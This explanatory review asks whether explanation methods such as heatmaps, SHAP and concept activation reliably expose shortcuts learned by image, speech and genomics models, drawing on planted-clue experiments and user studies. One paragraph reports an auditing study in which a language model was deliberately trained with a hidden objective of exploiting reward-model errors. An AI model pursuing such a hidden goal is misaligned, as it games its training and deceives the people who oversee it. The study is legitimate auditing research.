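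The paper's intervention test used pictures of trucks instead of X-rays. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, a general model that learned to match images with their captions. BiLRP showed that CLIP also relied on text, in this case a logo on pictures of garbage trucks, which earlier work had reported as a shortcut in other models. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted the logo onto pictures of eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP dropped from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of its errors were now trucks mislabeled as garbage trucks. Removing ten text-sensitive components from CLIP brought the accuracy back to 85.0%. A fault like this can affect every classifier built on the same foundation model.

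Kauffmann and colleagues' example from industrial inspection makes a better case for explanations. A simple program found defective products by measuring how much a picture differed from pictures of faultless ones. To learn why it worked surprisingly well, they used a version of LRP that broke down the score by fineness of detail as well as by location. This showed that part of the score came from fine, noise-like detail all over the image. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all pictures before training largely solved the problem. So an explanation can reveal a clue that covers the whole image, if researchers choose a form of explanation that can show it.

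### Asthma and silence

Explanation methods are unnecessary if people can read the model itself. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It adds up separate contributions:

risk score = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each f_ij covers a pair of facts. Doctors can inspect and correct every curve. In the curve for asthma, having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The recorded patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

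An external test might not have caught the asthma pattern, since it would appear wherever hospitals give asthma patients extra care. A project in the 1990s had already found it in a simple rule-based model, and the team then decided against using its more accurate neural networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. The 2015 model also showed two similar patterns the earlier project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation.

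Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, found shortcuts in clinical speech data by removing the evidence that models should rely on. They examined five collections of recordings used to build models for conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. An earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease almost perfectly from the silent parts of recordings, so they trained models on silence alone, on the first second alone and on full recordings. In TORGO, a collection for the speech disorder dysarthria, one set of sound measurements gave an F-score of 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on full recordings. But in one of the Parkinson's collections, the same measurements gave 0.59 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings of reading and conversation. The TORGO scores are also rough, because the collection has only 15 speakers, about three of whom were in the test set.

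Jouaiti and Ma used an explanation method only after these tests. They calculated Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, for the TORGO models and found that the most important measurements concerned loudness, which can depend on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. After they evened out the loudness of the recordings, the model trained on silence still scored 0.92, so loudness could not have been the only clue.

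## Are the successes cherry-picked? The charge and the blind tests

Several of the best-known finds come from papers by researchers presenting their own explanation method, who had a reason to show cases where it worked. Critics call this cherry-picking, a word that covers three separate objections: that failures go unreported, that whoever found the flaw already suspected it, and that the methods find only visible flaws confined to one spot.

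In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They say many papers present individual, highly successful uses of a method, often on toy models. Their survey covers methods for studying the inside of networks, not heatmaps of inputs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, raise the same problem for heatmaps and add that people who judge by eye may pick flattering examples without meaning to. A few examples can mislead because people generalize from them. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, someone who says a model relies on a watermark usually means it does so in any image with the watermark, not just in the images they looked at.

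Finding a shortcut is also less impressive if the researchers knew where to look, as with the wolf and husky classifier. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, because it can reinforce what researchers already believe. Räuker and colleagues want methods that reveal failures nobody had thought of. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, write that people often discover shortcuts "manually by chance or intuition". In one of their examples, language models judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers experimented with the inputs and found that models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences.

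The objection about visible flaws is partly that focusing on best cases favors methods that can explain only simple things, as Räuker and colleagues argue. For a heatmap, the simplest shortcut to reveal is a small object in one place, such as the photographer's tag on the horse pictures.

### A count from genomics

Unreported failures are hard to count, but *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) counts what researchers do report, using 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that mention explanation methods in genomics. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and its output agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time.

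In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one explanation method. Most papers reported one to three successes, typically without saying whether the researchers had looked at other examples. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the explanations, and only 2.81% relied on laboratory experiments.

An explanation counts as a success here if it matched known biology, for example by highlighting a stretch of DNA where a certain protein binds. The count therefore covers biological findings, not shortcuts. It makes selective reporting of shortcuts more plausible, but does not show how many searches for shortcuts have failed.

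Zhou and colleagues also tested five explanation methods on models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. For one protein with a long, distinctive binding site, all five methods highlighted the right area reasonably well. For two others, the highlighted area almost never overlapped with the binding site, although a researcher could find single examples that looked convincing. The explanations for these two may still have been accurate, because the proteins bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and a model may have learned to recognize the mix instead of the site. An accurate explanation would then highlight something other than the binding site.

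### A planted tag, stripe and blur

Räuker and colleagues recommend a fairer test, in which researchers implant flaws and see whether a method helps people find them. Adebayo and colleagues did this with shortcuts, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three clues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared models that relied on the clue with normal models.

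They tested four feature attribution methods. Three of them, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, measure how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. The fourth, guided backpropagation, also works backward from the output but discards negative signals on the way. The researchers compared heatmaps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, and used it for three measures:

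- **Known shortcut:** how closely the heatmap of a model that uses the clue resembles an ideal heatmap that highlights only the clue. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the heatmaps of the two kinds of model are on images without the clue. A high score is bad, because someone who sees only such images would get no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the heatmaps of the two kinds of model are on images with the clue. A high score is bad, because the method may then highlight a clue that the model ignores. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

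The table shows the range of average scores for the tag across the three sets of images.

| Measure | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

The methods often highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also when it didn't. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmaps were closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). A person who saw only the normal model's heatmaps could easily have concluded that it used a shortcut.

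Some of these alarms may reflect small real effects, since adding the tag could have shifted a normal model's scores slightly even though it rarely changed the answer. But a heatmap that makes a slight influence look decisive is a poor guide to whether the model is safe to use.

All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. Concept activation showed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms. It worked only when the researchers tested the planted clue itself, since the scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal a problem. Training point ranking also depended on choosing a test image that contained the clue.

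### Does the score support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the methods don't reveal a tag or stripes to someone who doesn't know about them. But they call a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. All the methods except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, so the heatmaps of the two kinds of model looked quite different even on images without the tag. By this measure, that difference should count in the methods' favor.

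A user might still not notice anything, because someone checking a model usually has no sound version to compare it with, and an unusual heatmap may not look suspicious. Two sound models trained separately might also produce heatmaps that differ this much. Without a comparison between two such models, a score of 0.35 is weak evidence either way.

The scale may not carry over to other experiments either. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for random images. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the measure to artificial heatmaps of pure noise and got 0.996. They got almost the same score, 0.991, for artificial heatmaps they had designed to reveal the shortcut, so in their setting the measure could not distinguish an ideal explanation from a useless one.

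### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blind test with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

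| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the shortcut model. This is the best direct evidence that explanations don't reliably expose an unsuspected shortcut. But its median rating was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one, so the explanations may have made participants more cautious. Participants shown influential training images were equally cautious about the normal model. With heatmaps and concept activation, the shortcut model's median was a point below the normal model's, which suggests that some participants noticed a difference.

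Only the participants who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2. Those who had the warning but saw only predictions still gave it a 4.

Some of the same researchers had run an earlier test, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). They trained a model on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The model could classify the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the attribution methods correctly highlighted the background. In a user study, 54 participants rated models that classified dog breeds. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model with a shortcut and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants said that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model.

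### What a trained classifier could detect

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether explanations contain information about a shortcut that people fail to see by replacing the human judge with a classifier. For each planted clue, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged explanations from the remaining 60 models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

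The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the clues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The researchers tested Integrated Gradients heatmaps, a ranking of influential training examples, and a method that extracts concepts from the model. The table shows how often the classifier was right.

| Images | Planted clue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
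|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes | stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes | noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes | square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes | stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes | noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The most surprising results are for images that did not contain the clue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. With heatmaps of these images, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time for 3D shapes and 59% to 69% for flat ones. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3D heatmaps that would have told a person about the shortcut, though this is an observation and not the result of a user test. The noise result also shows that heatmaps can contain information about a clue that has no particular location.

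This is good evidence that explanations can contain signs of an unknown shortcut, but weaker evidence that they help people find one. The classifier learned from 140 models labeled by whether they used that clue. Someone with one model and no idea what might be wrong with it cannot train such a classifier.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) offers a more practical way to deal with images that lack the clue. The researchers added a patch to training pictures of sheep, then explained the model's decision on a picture without the patch. An ordinary heatmap could not highlight the patch because it was not in that picture. The researchers then traced the decision back to the most influential training pictures, which showed sheep with the patch, and their method could highlight it there. A person would still have to look at those pictures and recognize the patch as a problem.

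### Planted clues in X-rays and speech

Results also depend on the explanation method and the shape of the clue. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three clues in chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines and a slanted obstruction at the bottom. They varied the share of these X-rays with the clue from 0% to 100%, and tested six explanation methods on images where adding the clue changed the model's answer. They measured how much of the clue was in each method's top-ranked 10% of pixels, and how much the explanation changed when they removed the clue.

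SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP, which estimates how much patches of the image contribute to the prediction, was excellent at finding the tag but did poorly on the thin lines. Attri-Net, a network that the same group had designed to be interpretable, gave the most balanced results and was the only method to show the lines clearly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the clue to a similar degree whether or not the model relied on it. This helps explain why it had both the best known-shortcut scores and high false-alarm scores in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, because a method that always highlights tags will appear to work whenever a tag really is the cause.

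Sun and colleagues say that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behavior, but they knew each clue and its location, and no users took part. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), gives a better idea of what a user might notice. For each disease, the network produces a single picture of the features it uses to detect that disease, and the planted text "CXR-ROOM1" was clearly legible in the picture for an enlarged heart. A user can see the text without having to choose the right X-ray, but this works only for networks with this design.

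In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut by adding coughs to recordings of happy speech, then trained a model to recognize emotions. Its AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 without the coughs to 0.943 with them. They explained its decisions using a method similar to LIME that silences parts of a recording. The explanations ranked segments containing a cough above the others, with an average AUC of 0.92.

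The researchers write that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. That is plausible, since a cough is easy to recognize, but they didn't test the claim on anyone. In their example, the explanation of a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, though less than the word "great". They suggest that the cough did affect this model slightly, because its training data probably contained few coughs. A developer would need to compare the sizes of such effects before concluding that a model had learned a shortcut.

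In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then ran a blind test in which four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. The successful teams could combine explanation methods with searches of the training data and tests of the model's behavior, so the result does not show what explanations would have achieved alone. Unlike an ordinary developer, the teams also knew they were looking for a hidden flaw.

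### What a confirmed find proves

The best defense of the famous cases is that selective reporting cannot make a confirmed finding false. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the photographer's tag onto a picture of a car, the model answered "horse". That result would still hold for that model if a hundred other searches had found nothing. The same applies to the model's use of the borders in aeroplane pictures, which nobody had suspected. One such case is enough to show that explanation methods can reveal an unsuspected shortcut.

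The evidence is not enough to say how often explanation methods catch shortcuts, because that would require a record of every search, including those that found nothing. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a procedure for text classifiers that keeps part of such a record. The procedure starts with a list of suspected clues, each associated with a particular answer. For each clue, it takes texts that contain the clue but have a different correct answer, and checks whether the model gives the associated answer more often than it does for texts without the clue. Only clues that pass this screening go on to an intervention test. Researchers can then report how many suspected clues they tested and how many were confirmed, but not how many shortcuts were missing from their list.

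Without a detection rate, nobody can tell how reassuring it is when a heatmap shows no shortcut. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, a 2019 paper on skin cancer models, makes this point with heatmaps that highlighted the dark corners of some images. The paper treats a heatmap that highlights an irrelevant region as a reason to ignore the prediction, but does not treat one that highlights the lesion as proof that the model has learned something medically meaningful.

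A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate. Let p be the share of models that use a shortcut and d the share of those shortcuts that a method reveals, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model uses a shortcut is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If half of all models use a shortcut and the method reveals nine in ten of them, finding no shortcut in a model lowers the probability that it uses one from 50% to 9%. If the method reveals only two in ten, the probability is still 44%.
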